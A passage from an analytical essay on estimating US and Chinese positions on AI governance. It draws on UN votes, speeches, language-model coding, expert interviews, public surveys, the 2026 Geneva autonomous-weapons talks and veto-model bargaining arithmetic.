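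Kim and colleagues tested their model on the US Senate. It could place the other senators even when it had only the party leaders' votes, because senators who talk alike tend to vote alike. A similar model could place countries on AI even though there have been few votes.

When a state's votes and speeches are combined, the speeches can dominate the estimate. Four ideal votes on AI would locate a state with a standard error of 0.42, as calculated earlier. Suppose its speeches locate it with a standard error of 0.2. Weighting each source by its precision gives a combined standard error of 0.18, but the speeches supply 82% of the weight. If the speeches mostly reflect style, the combined position will too, even though its small standard error makes it look trustworthy.

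The Senate results show a hint of this problem. Kim and colleagues found two stable dimensions, one ideological and one that reflected senators' leadership roles. At the UN, the second dimension might well separate countries that speak for a group, such as the EU or the G77, from those that speak only for themselves.

### What UN speeches on AI would allow

Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, told delegates that 128 delegations had raised AI in the 2026 General Debate, up from five in 2022. That is about two-thirds of the 194 that spoke, and more than addressed climate change or human rights. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports an earlier count, which may have used different rules, of two speeches in 2017 and about 39 in 2023. Both counts measure how much attention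 states give AI rather than what positions they take on it.

No published study appears to have placed UN speeches on AI on a scale. The nearest work sorts texts into categories. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) groups the AI speeches and statements of African leaders and ministers into three types, including "Governance Advocates", who stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers", who combine these with strong ambitions for development. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024) describes a pilot in which a language model labelled UN policy documents on AI by theme. Many statements in such documents come from UN officials, so the themes are not evidence of what any state wants.

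The General Debate has the widest coverage, but each speech contains little about AI. A 1,451-word speech that devoted 5% of its length to AI would have about 70 words on it. If ten of those words separated speakers as sharply as "innovation" and "sovereignty" do in the example, and the researcher already knew every word's parameters, the standard error would be about 0.46 for a speaker's position and about 0.65 for the gap between two speakers. On this scale, a typical speaker is 1 away from the average. A gap between the United States and China would therefore have to be large to be distinguishable from noise.

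Models like Wordfish also struggle with small collections of text, according to Riesch, who cites *Computers, coders, and voters* by Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues. That study tested both Wordscores and Wordfish on the same party manifestos, covering 254 party positions in 33 elections.

Security Council speeches would give more words per speaker. The Council held meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, and the United States and China are permanent members. *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025) provides all public transcripts from 1946 to 2024 in machine-readable form. But the Council has only 15 members. Other states can take part in its open debates, as *The UN Security Council debates 1992-2023* (2019) notes, though those that ask to speak probably care most about the subject.

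The best material may be the written contributions that governments sent for the Secretary-General's report on military AI, which followed the Assembly's 2024 resolution. These governments all responded to the same request and weren't limited to a speech of a few minutes. But the contributions cover only military uses, and governments that sent nothing would be left out.

### Language models as readers

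A large language model can tell "support" from "reject", which removes the worst weakness of word counts. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) applies such models to the General Debate speeches of 2002 to 2007. A topic model selected the 200 of 1,138 speeches that seemed most relevant to the Iraq War. Language models then answered questions about each one, and the answers fell into three groups: for the war, against it and neutral. A researcher could use the same method to ask whether a government favours a binding treaty on AI or a larger role for the UN.

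The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but indirect. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) uses language models to rate how favourably US Secretaries of State speak about other countries. These ratings correlate at 0.82 with how closely those countries' UN votes align with US votes, so the two measures share about two-thirds of their variation. The correlation is stable across Secretaries.

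That is much higher than the 0.54 that Finke and Risse found, but the models were assessing attitudes to countries, not policies. They also had prior information that Britain is an American ally and Iran is not, which alone could produce a fairly high correlation. It is harder to tell whether a delegate wants binding limits on AI or only voluntary ones, and the models have less prior information to use. A proper test would compare the models' answers with those of people who had read the same passages on AI in the original languages.

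### How language models vote

A model can also lean towards one side. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, measured this by having four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted by a divided vote between 1946 and 2025. He gave each model the full text and told it to judge only the content, not to represent any country, and to answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose. He then added the answers to the real voting record and estimated ideal points for models and states together.

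The table compares the models with the five permanent members of the Security Council, using average distances for 2001 to 2025.

| Model | Resolutions supported | Closest permanent member | Distance from it | Distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | Russia | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | Russia | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | Russia | 0.18 | 2.0 |
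| DeepSeek | 37.8% | France | 0.41 | 1.5 |

All four language models were furthest from the United States, although American companies made three of them. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was closest to France. On 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported, GPT-5 voted yes 96.1% of the time and DeepSeek 36.1%.

The results don't show that three of the models share Russia's outlook. The same three were closest to China by similarity scores, which don't allow for how divisive each resolution is. The resolutions had all passed, and many combined a widely shared aim, such as ending hunger, with disputed provisions on trade or aid. A model that approves of the aim tends to approve the whole text. Most governments do the same. Mexico supported 92.6% of the resolutions and China 84.8%. Chupilkin suggests that the models reflect principles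 common in their training texts more than any state's strategy.

The experiment also used only one prompt, in English, and each model answered it once. Different wording or another language might have changed the votes. Newer models have replaced all four, and they may vote differently.

Voting on a resolution is also a different task from reading a speech. A model that would support nearly everything the UN adopts can still recognise that an American speech rejects a UN role in AI. The lean is more likely to matter in ambiguous passages. If a delegate says that the UN should concentrate on its core missions, a reader who regards UN work on AI as normal might take this as opposition, and another as a general remark about budgets. Chupilkin cites earlier research showing that models can agree with human coders on average yet deviate in a consistent political direction on difficult cases.

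Such a lean can create a false gap between two countries, as can mistakes that are more common in one language than in another. Adding more speeches does not remove the gap. Averaging several models helps only if they lean in different directions, and three of these four leaned the same way. Chupilkin advises researchers to use more than one model, record the exact versions and prompts, keep the cases on which the models disagree, and check difficult cases against human judgement. For a comparison of the United States and China, those checks should also include passages on which all the models agree, because a shared lean would not show up as disagreement.

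## Asking experts and the public where states stand

People who have negotiated with a government often know more about what it wants than its votes or speeches reveal. Since the late 1990s, political scientists have interviewed such people about European Union laws. The largest dataset from these interviews is Decision-Making in the European Union (DEU), by Robert Thomson and others. Interviews are useful for studying the EU's Council, where governments negotiate, because votes there understate disagreement. Openly opposing a decision in the Council is almost taboo, as Bicchi and Arregui (2025) explain in *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU*. The UN's adoption of the 2024 AI resolutions by consensus may also have understated disagreement.

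### Issues, positions and salience

Researchers first ask insiders which issues in a proposed law are the most contested. For each issue, the insiders define the two ends of a scale from 0 to 100 and place each government's preferred outcome on it. They also place the final decision and, if there is one, the status quo. Votes and speeches don't show where these two points fall. *A new dataset on decision making in the European Union* (Thomson, Arregui and colleagues, 2012) covers 331 issues in 125 proposals, using 349 interviews.

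Stokman and Thomson (2015), in *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations*, used the same approach for the Paris climate talks. One of their issues was how legally binding the duty to cut emissions should be:

- 0: no binding agreement;
- 30: a binding agreement without national targets;
- 50: a binding agreement that obliges each country to have a target, but not to meet it;
- 70: the same, plus a duty to measure, report and verify;
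- 100: binding national targets as well.

They put the United States at 40, and took this to mean it was fairly indifferent between 30 and 50. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) placed the final Paris Agreement at 70. If the alternative was no agreement, at 0, a state at 40 should accept anything below 80, so the American signature is consistent with the estimate of 40.

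The researchers also record salience, or how much each government cares about an issue, again from 0 to 100. Stokman and Thomson define it as both how much effort a government puts into an issue and how inflexible it is on that issue. These can differ, since a government may lobby hard and still be willing to settle.

A common way to predict the outcome is to average the positions, weighting each by salience and power:

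outcome = (sum of c_i × s_i × x_i) / (sum of c_i × s_i)

where c_i is the power of state i, s_i its salience and x_i its position. Stokman and Thomson gave the United States and China 100 each for power and the EU 75. Take the earlier invented example, with the United States at 20 and China at 60 on regulatory strictness. If they are equally powerful but the salience is 80 for the United States and 40 for China, the predicted outcome is 33.

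That prediction would be wrong for an agency with vetoes if the status quo were 30, because the United States would block a move to 33. Salience is more useful for working out which packages could pass. In the earlier package, strictness rose from 30 to 35 and funding for poorer countries from 0 to 15, while the United States wanted 20 on both. A state's loss is its distance from the outcome on each issue, multiplied by that issue's salience and added up. With a salience of 50% on both issues, the American loss falls from 15 to 10, and the United States accepts. With 90% on strictness and 20% on funding, its loss rises from 13 to 14.5, and the United States refuses. China accepts either way because the package brings it closer to what it wants on both issues.

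Stokman and Thomson found possible trades of this kind between the United States and China. In one, the United States would concede on who pays for climate finance, and China would concede on how far duties should differ between rich and poor countries.

### How accurate the placements are

Researchers check the interviews against official documents and ask more than one insider where they can. Positions coded from ministers' public debates in the Council also correlate highly with the DEU positions on the same issues. But Bicchi and Arregui say that researchers still cannot obtain confidence measures for interview data, and that ethical concerns about sharing transcripts make the work hard to replicate.

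Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, suggests that a standard deviation of 8 points is about the least error one could expect in a position. If the errors for two states are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 11 points. The method could show that two governments are 40 points apart, but a measured gap of 10 could easily be noise.

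Another check is whether the positions predict decisions. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén distinguish procedural models, which are based on the formal rules about who can propose and who can veto, from bargaining models, which focus on the informal talks before the formal procedure. Bargaining models have usually predicted EU decisions better, which might suggest that vetoes matter less than the theory implies.

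Slapin shows that measurement error alone could produce this result. He simulated 150 issues on which one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and the other can veto it, then added random error to the positions and tested which model fitted best. When the error had a standard deviation of 2, the correct model always beat the bargaining model. It did so in 77% of simulations when the standard deviation was 4, and in less than 2% when it was 8.

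Errors in estimated positions affect the veto model more than the bargaining model because the veto model can double them. With the status quo at 0, a veto holder at 20 accepts anything up to 40. If the researcher wrongly puts it at 28, the predicted limit is 56. The bargaining model works more like an average, so errors partly cancel out.

In *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, Franchino and Mariotto (2022) confirm that the bargaining model predicts well. But a procedural model also predicted well once they assumed that failing to agree would be very harmful. Procedural models may have done badly elsewhere partly because researchers misjudged what would happen without an agreement.

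### The test in Paris

The climate talks resemble a negotiation over AI more than EU lawmaking does, because the United States and China took part and no court could force either to comply. Sprinz and colleagues covered 13 issues and 16 countries or groups. They took positions mainly from 185 submissions and statements and added interviews, so their data partly overlap with what content analysis would find. Weiler's *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations* also combines interviews with coded statements on eight issues.

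Sprinz and colleagues published their predictions before the final round. They used two models, one in which countries trade concessions across issues and one in which they bargain on each issue separately and may coerce each other. They also asked 38 experts to predict the outcome.

| Prediction | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 |
| Individual experts | 20.8 |
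| Trades across all issues | 24.4 |
| Trades within related issues only | 18.6 |
| Separate bargaining with coercion | 19.5 |
| Guessing 50 on every issue | 18.8 |

The last row follows from the outcomes the study reports, but the study does not include it. Even with data on positions, salience and power, the models did no better than guessing the middle of every scale. The models could be at fault, so this doesn't show that the positions were wrong.

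Averaging the experts' predictions helped, but the average was still typically about 15 points off. The predictions on each issue had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so if the experts' errors had been independent, the average of 38 predictions would typically have been only about 3 points off. Much of the error was therefore probably shared by the whole group, and adding more experts of the same kind would not have removed it.

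Some of the error may also come from how the outcomes were measured. After the conference, Sprinz and colleagues asked 12 other experts to place the agreement on the same scales. Six did, and on eight of the 13 issues their answers ranged over more than 20 points. One negotiator said the parties spent much of a follow-up conference in May 2016 working out what they had decided. If experts disagree this much about a published text, they are likely to disagree at least as much about what a government privately wants.

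The result on verification is relevant to an AI agency with inspectors. Stokman and Thomson forecast that China would hold out against an emerging compromise at 57. China joined the final agreement even though Sprinz and colleagues put it at 70, which is stricter. Either China's opening position was not its real limit, or it accepted stricter checks in return for something else.

### A questionnaire for an AI agency

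None of the expert datasets described above places the United States and China on AI governance. The closest in subject may be the latest version of DEU, *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026), which covers 113 issues from the European Parliament's 2019–2024 term, when the EU passed its AI law. But it gives positions for party groups and EU institutions, so it could not be used to measure the gap between the United States and China.

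A questionnaire on an international agency might use scales like these:

| Issue | 0 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | None; governments report on themselves | Visits to declared data centres by agreement | Visits to any site at short notice |
| Largest training run allowed without approval | No limit | 10^26 operations | 10^24 operations |
| Military systems | All exempt | Weapons exempt, but not the general models they use | None exempt |
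| Open models | No restrictions | Release only after safety tests | No release above a set capability |
| Breaches of the rules | A public report | Recommended sanctions | Binding orders to shut down |

For each issue, experts would say what each government would choose if it could decide alone, how much it cares about the issue, and what would happen without an agreement. They should also give the strictest and laxest rules the government would accept. This would separate real limits from bargaining positions and give the winset directly, without assuming that a government minds a rule 10 points too strict as much as one 10 points too lax.

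The scales would need care, because a ten-point gap is only meaningful if it matters about as much at one end as at the other, and that may not be true for training limits. Some governments will also have no position. China and Brazil had no clear position on emissions goals for 2050, and the model with trades across all issues predicted 69 on that scale when the outcome was 10.

The choice of experts also affects the results. In the Paris survey, 82% of those who replied came from the UN climate group that includes Western Europe and the United States. For AI, American and Chinese experts should each place both governments. If the Americans put China at 20 on inspections and the Chinese put it at 50, the average of 35 would hide the most important result, which is their disagreement. Researchers could do fewer interviews if they started with documents, as a team studying the eurozone reforms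 did with about 5,000 sources.

Other studies examine people's own views on AI rather than their judgments of where states stand. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) studied the attitudes of members of the European Parliament before the AI law, and a 2025 Pew Research Center report compared the views of American AI experts with those of the American public. Politicians' own views may influence a decision, but an AI researcher's support for strict rules is not evidence that the White House wants them.

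### What citizens want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people online in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each country's sample had at least 2,000 people, with quotas for age, gender and education.

The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came either from governments or from technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents saw nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

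Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (about 56% against 44%). Those figures include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

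| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | No significant preference | Governments | National |
| Britain, Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| India, South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |

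The United States and China, the countries most likely to hold vetoes in an AI agency, were the only two whose respondents did not favour international rules. In the pooled responses, the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, the subject on which the United States had just voted against UN talks.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments' policies are out of step with what citizens want. They find the American approach, which stresses innovation and leaves much to companies, the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. They also say that China's approach diverges on the level at which AI is regulated, but this is true only when it is compared with the pooled results, because Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

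### From public opinion to a government's ideal point

Even in a democracy, the government's ideal point can differ from the public's preference. The United States reversed its position on military AI at the UN in 2025 after a change of president, and public opinion on AI is unlikely to have reversed in the same year. Voters choose a president on many issues, and the experiment did not measure how much AI matters to them compared with prices or immigration. The people with the most influence may also have different preferences from the rest of the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others.

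Public opinion is better evidence of which rules a democratic government could sustain than of where it stands now. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching public preferences are more likely to last. A future American president who wanted stricter rules might meet little public resistance, although companies and the Senate could still obstruct them.

In China the link between public opinion and government policy is weaker, because citizens cannot vote the government out. Officials may still pay attention to opinion to avoid unrest, but a survey cannot show which views they act on. Respondents may also be cautious about criticising official policy. They preferred national rules, although the government calls for a central UN role, so they don't seem to have simply repeated its policy. But the government also insists on each country's right to regulate in its own way, and their answer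 could reflect that.

The experiment's options are also too broad to show how far apart the two countries are. American and Chinese respondents both preferred rules made by "government authorities", but they were presumably thinking of very different governments. A preference for safety over innovation does not show how large a training run people would allow. To learn what limits the public might place on either government, a survey would have to ask about something an agency would do, such as sending foreign inspectors into the country's data centres.

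## How far the measures agree on the United States and China

Each kind of evidence about the United States and China covers somewhat different years and issues, and some kinds have little to do with AI. In the table, S is the vote similarity score, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Evidence | Period | Issues | Result for the two powers | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote scaling | 1971–2025 | Foreign policy in general | Far apart, further in 2025 | The American position is too extreme to measure precisely |
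| Recorded votes on AI | 2023–2026 | Mostly military AI | S between 0 and 1 in 2024–25, −0.5 in 2025–26 | At most four votes a session |
| Sponsorship of the main AI resolutions | 2024 | Civilian AI | Each sponsored the other's text | Joining cost little |
| AI declarations | 2023–2026 | Safety, military AI, general principles | Same choice on 4 of 7, about what chance would give | Governments can refuse for opposite reasons |
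| Policy documents | Mostly 2023–2026 | Risks, open models, standards, the UN | Close on safety checks and open models, opposed on standards and the UN | Results depend on the coder's questions |
| First Committee speeches | 1993–2019 | Arms control | Same side of both dimensions | Word use may not reflect policy |
| Expert interviews | None on AI | None on AI | No estimate | Experts can share the same mistake |
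| Survey of citizens | December 2025 | Aims and authors of AI rules | Americans preferred safety to innovation, Chinese respondents had no clear preference | Public opinion is not government policy |
| Leaders' joint statements | 2024–2026 | Human control of military decisions | Agreement in principle | Neither side has said what it requires |

The evidence is most consistent on the UN's role. The plans of July 2025, the vote on the scientific panel and general voting records all indicate that China wants the UN to lead on AI governance and the United States does not. General votes and votes on AI both show the gap widening in 2025, mostly because the United States moved. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States turned against many kinds of UN text that year, which affects both measures. The plans are better evidence because the White House wrote its own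 for American agencies, not for a UN audience.

The two governments look closest on keeping humans in control of weapons, and on some questions of scope that never come to a vote. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons used by a group of government experts. Most states wanted to delete it. Keeping the word could narrow any future rules, because a system built only to destroy equipment might fall outside them.

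Some of the results conflict. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored the other's resolution, but in 2025 their votes moved apart. This difference is mostly due to timing, since the United States reversed its votes on the same subjects after its president changed.

In February 2026, the United States and China made the same choice on two declarations but opposite choices on the UN panel. Because these choices came in the same month, the date can't explain the difference, and the issue and the forum must account for most of it.

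The measured gap between policy documents depends heavily on the method. Changing one question about open models raised the average gap between the two countries' July 2025 plans from 1 to 1.5, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Method also affects how the American record on the UN panel is read. The record shows a reversal within six months only if a researcher counts the August 2025 consensus as a yes.

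The disagreement between arms control speeches and general votes is harder to explain, because the method, the issue and the dates all differ. Comparing votes and speeches on arms control over the same years would isolate the effect of the method. Finke and Risse made this comparison for all countries together and found a correlation of 0.54 at best, so the difference in method alone could explain much of the disagreement.

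### How long an ideal point lasts

An estimate of what a government wants is of little use to people designing an institution if the government changes its mind before they finish. Donald Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 suggest this could happen. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

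One ideal point could fit all three remarks. On the scale of strictness, no rules might be at 0, "guardrails" at 15 and "robust regulation" at 50. A government that prefers guardrails to no rules would then have an ideal point above 7.5, and one that prefers no rules to robust regulation would have an ideal point below 25. Any ideal point between 7.5 and 25 would fit both November remarks. The "hoax" remark was about how likely a disaster is, and a president who thinks one unlikely can still want mild rules for other reasons.

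American policy towards China also changed less than the president's tone. Later in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump's condition about China is a bigger problem for the spatial model, which gives each state one ideal point whatever other states do. The condition suggests that the United States has at least two ideal points, one for rules that bind only American companies and a stricter one for rules that also bind Chinese companies. If these are at 5 and 20, the United States might consent to rules up to 40 from an agency that could verify Chinese compliance, but only up to 10 from one that could not. Trump's remark of 19 November counts against this reading,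 though. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he was objecting to global rules, and those would presumably bind China too.

The change of administration in 2025 is much stronger evidence of instability, because it reversed American votes and not just the president's wording. China's public language has hardly changed over a longer period. South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported that in December 2021 China's arms control envoy, Li Song, called for international rules on military AI and opposed using it "to seek absolute military superiority". In February 2026 the Chinese delegation in A Coruña asked countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", according to the readout in Geopolitechs. But China endorsed a military AI text in 2023 and refused later ones, so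 its willingness to endorse such texts can change even when its language doesn't. Xi also led China throughout, so nobody knows how much a change of leader would matter there.

A changing ideal point limits which rules can last. Suppose an American president at 50 and a Chinese government at 60 replace a status quo of 0 with a rule at 50, and the next president is at 20. China would veto any attempt to weaken the rule inside the agency. But if the United States can leave without penalty and return to having no rule, the new president will leave, because the rule is 30 points too strict and having no rule is only 20 points too lax. A rule at 35 would survive, because it is only 15 points too strict. Designers who want a rule to last therefore need to know the ideal points of both the government that signs and the least willing government likely to hold office later.

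### The Geneva conference as a test

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Of all the talks on AI so far, these most resemble an agency whose members have vetoes.

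One proposal, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, was for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. The other, from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, was for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty.

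Someone trying to predict the outcome could have used several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence available beforehand | Natural prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General votes | The United States on one side, China and Russia on the other | Wrong: the United States and Russia both resisted a treaty |
| Committee vote of October 2026 on autonomous weapons | The United States and Russia block a treaty, China does not | Right, but it did not reveal how differently the two would behave |
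| Arms control speeches to 2019 | The United States, China and Russia all resist | Right on two, apparently wrong on China |
| American working paper of 4 November | The United States accepts only non-binding work | Right |
| Russian statement in September | A dispute over who may speak | Right |

The conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but it did not authorise treaty negotiations and postponed deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

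The committee vote was a good guide to the size of the majority at the conference, though its size did not matter because the conference worked by consensus. In October, 163 states, or 84% of the UN's members, had supported the resolution on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. If all 98 are members of the convention, they make up 77% of its membership.

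The American working paper revealed more than the vote did. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. It ended up with two years instead of five, and with no commitment to a treaty.

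Russia had also given notice of its tactics, though neither a roll call nor a word count would have revealed them in advance. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate argued that the rules of procedure give regional organisations no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions, but accepted their participation at that meeting without setting a precedent (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026, automatic transcript). In November Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted an agenda, according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

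The United States and Russia had cast the same votes on autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026, but they behaved differently in Geneva. Diplomats said that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that advocacy groups also blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. But in Løvold's account, both countries gradually weakened the wording.

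An expert forecast also did well. In March, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, told Reuters that states would miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument (Le Poidevin). This was not hard to predict, since the talks had gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November, during the week of the conference, that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen, the agreement covers only major decisions. The American delegation mentioned the leaders' discussion in Geneva but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Two governments can therefore agree on a principle and still be far apart on whether to make it law, which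 is measured on a separate scale.

### What the drafts revealed

The Geneva drafts leaked almost hour by hour, revealing what governments refused, which final texts usually omit. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty kept weakening their proposal overnight. They replaced the "protocol", a binding addition to the convention, with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

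Refusals like these put an upper limit on a state's ideal point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no new mandate is at 0, the final text at 10 and the two o'clock text at 30. If Russia truly preferred no mandate to the text at 30, its ideal point is below 15, and its acceptance of the final text means the point is above 5. But Russia may have refused only because it expected a better offer, in which case the refusal sets no upper limit. Its head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind, which could have been true or a bargaining tactic.

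The drafts are much less informative about the United States and China. Once Russia had rejected the two o'clock text, nobody needed to find out whether the United States would have accepted it. According to Bot Mutiny, China was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. China could say so at little risk while Russia and the United States were resisting. Its statement would be much better evidence of its position if it had been the only state able to block the treaty.

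The timing adds to the uncertainty, because the new mandate runs to the end of 2028 and the next American president takes office in January 2029. Even if the expert group produces a binding text, Trump's successor would probably decide whether to ratify it.

### How measurement error changes the winset

The veto model makes some errors costly and others harmless. Take the invented ideal points from the start, with the United States at 20 and China at 60. With the status quo q below both, the upper limit on what both accept is

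limit = 2 × (the lower of the two ideal points) − q

At q = 0, an error of 10 in the American position therefore moves the limit by 20, while the same error for China changes nothing. From other starting points, the same errors have different effects:

| Status quo | True winset | United States put at 10 | United States put at 30 | China put at 50 | China put at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |
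| 25 | nothing | nothing | 25 to 35 | nothing | nothing |
| 40 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 55 | nothing | nothing | nothing | 45 to 55 | nothing |
| 80 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 80 | 20 to 80 | 60 to 80 |

When the status quo is at 40, halfway between the two states, an error of 10 in either state's position makes no difference. When it is at 25 or 55, the same error can produce a false prediction of agreement, but only if it moves the nearer state to the other side of the status quo. When it is at 80, China is the nearer state, and an error in China's position counts double.

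If each estimate has a standard error of 8, roughly the best that Slapin thinks interviews can achieve, we can calculate how likely random errors are to produce a wrong prediction. With the status quo at 0, both states would accept a rule at 30, but there is a 27% chance that the estimate of the American position falls below 15 and wrongly implies a veto. With the status quo at 40, the chance of wrongly predicting that the states could agree on some rule is only about 1%. A prediction of deadlock can therefore be quite safe even when the data are poor, provided the status quo is well inside the gap between the two states' positions.

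There are hardly any binding international rules on AI, so for most proposals the status quo is near 0 and the United States is probably the state nearer to it. China's exact position then makes little difference. Errors in estimating the United States' position would count double, but vote scaling is least precise for the United States because its recent votes put it at the very edge of the scale. Interviews or negotiating drafts that showed the strictest rule Washington would accept would be more useful than a better estimate of China's ideal point.

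Errors about the status quo also matter. If researchers put it at 0 when existing rules already amount to 10, they predict a range of 0 to 40, twice as wide as the true range of 10 to 30.

### Russia, the European Union and India

Other governments might also demand vetoes. Whether an extra veto would shrink the winset depends on the new member's position, and the evidence suggests that the answer differs for Russia, the European Union and India.

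| Possible veto holder | Military AI | Civilian AI | Likely effect of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Voted against all seven military texts since 2023 | Wrote its own UN draft and joined China's AI organisation | Lower limit on weapons rules |
| European Union | Members divided over binding rules | Has a binding AI law, opposed Russia's UN draft | Small effect on new safety rules, harder to relax them later |
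| India | Opposed the 2023 text on autonomous weapons, but not the 2026 one | Hosted the New Delhi summit | Unclear |

Russia's position on weapons is the easiest to establish, because its votes, its refusals in Geneva and its absence from the A Coruña text are consistent. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists Russia with China, Israel and the United States among the countries that refused to sign in A Coruña. If Russia were at 5 on a scale of weapons rules with the status quo at 0, its veto would cut the limit from 40 to 10. An agency concerned only with civilian AI would face a different Russian position, because Russia has asked for a UN role in that area.

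Measuring the European Union's position first requires deciding whether to treat it as one member or 27. As a single member, it would have one ideal point, probably on the strict side of the United States. If its 27 members joined separately, as they have in the weapons convention, each would have a veto, and they do not all agree about weapons. Bot Mutiny lists European states among those willing to accept a new protocol, but also lists France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Some governments may have been open to a protocol while preferring something weaker.

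The evidence on India is the thinnest. Its change on autonomous weapons may reflect different wording as much as a new policy, and Indian respondents' preference for international AI rules is weak evidence of what their government would accept. With the status quo at 0, India's veto would not shrink the winset if its true ideal point were anywhere above 20. If its ideal point were 15, the winset's upper limit would fall from 40 to 30.

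Adding veto holders also makes measurement error more misleading. Suppose every member's true ideal point is 40 and the status quo is 0, so the true limit is 80. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 10, the lower of two estimates averages about 34, and the predicted limit averages 69. With five members, the lowest estimate averages about 28, and the predicted limit averages 57. A researcher could conclude that a larger agency would be more deadlocked even though all its members wanted the same rule.
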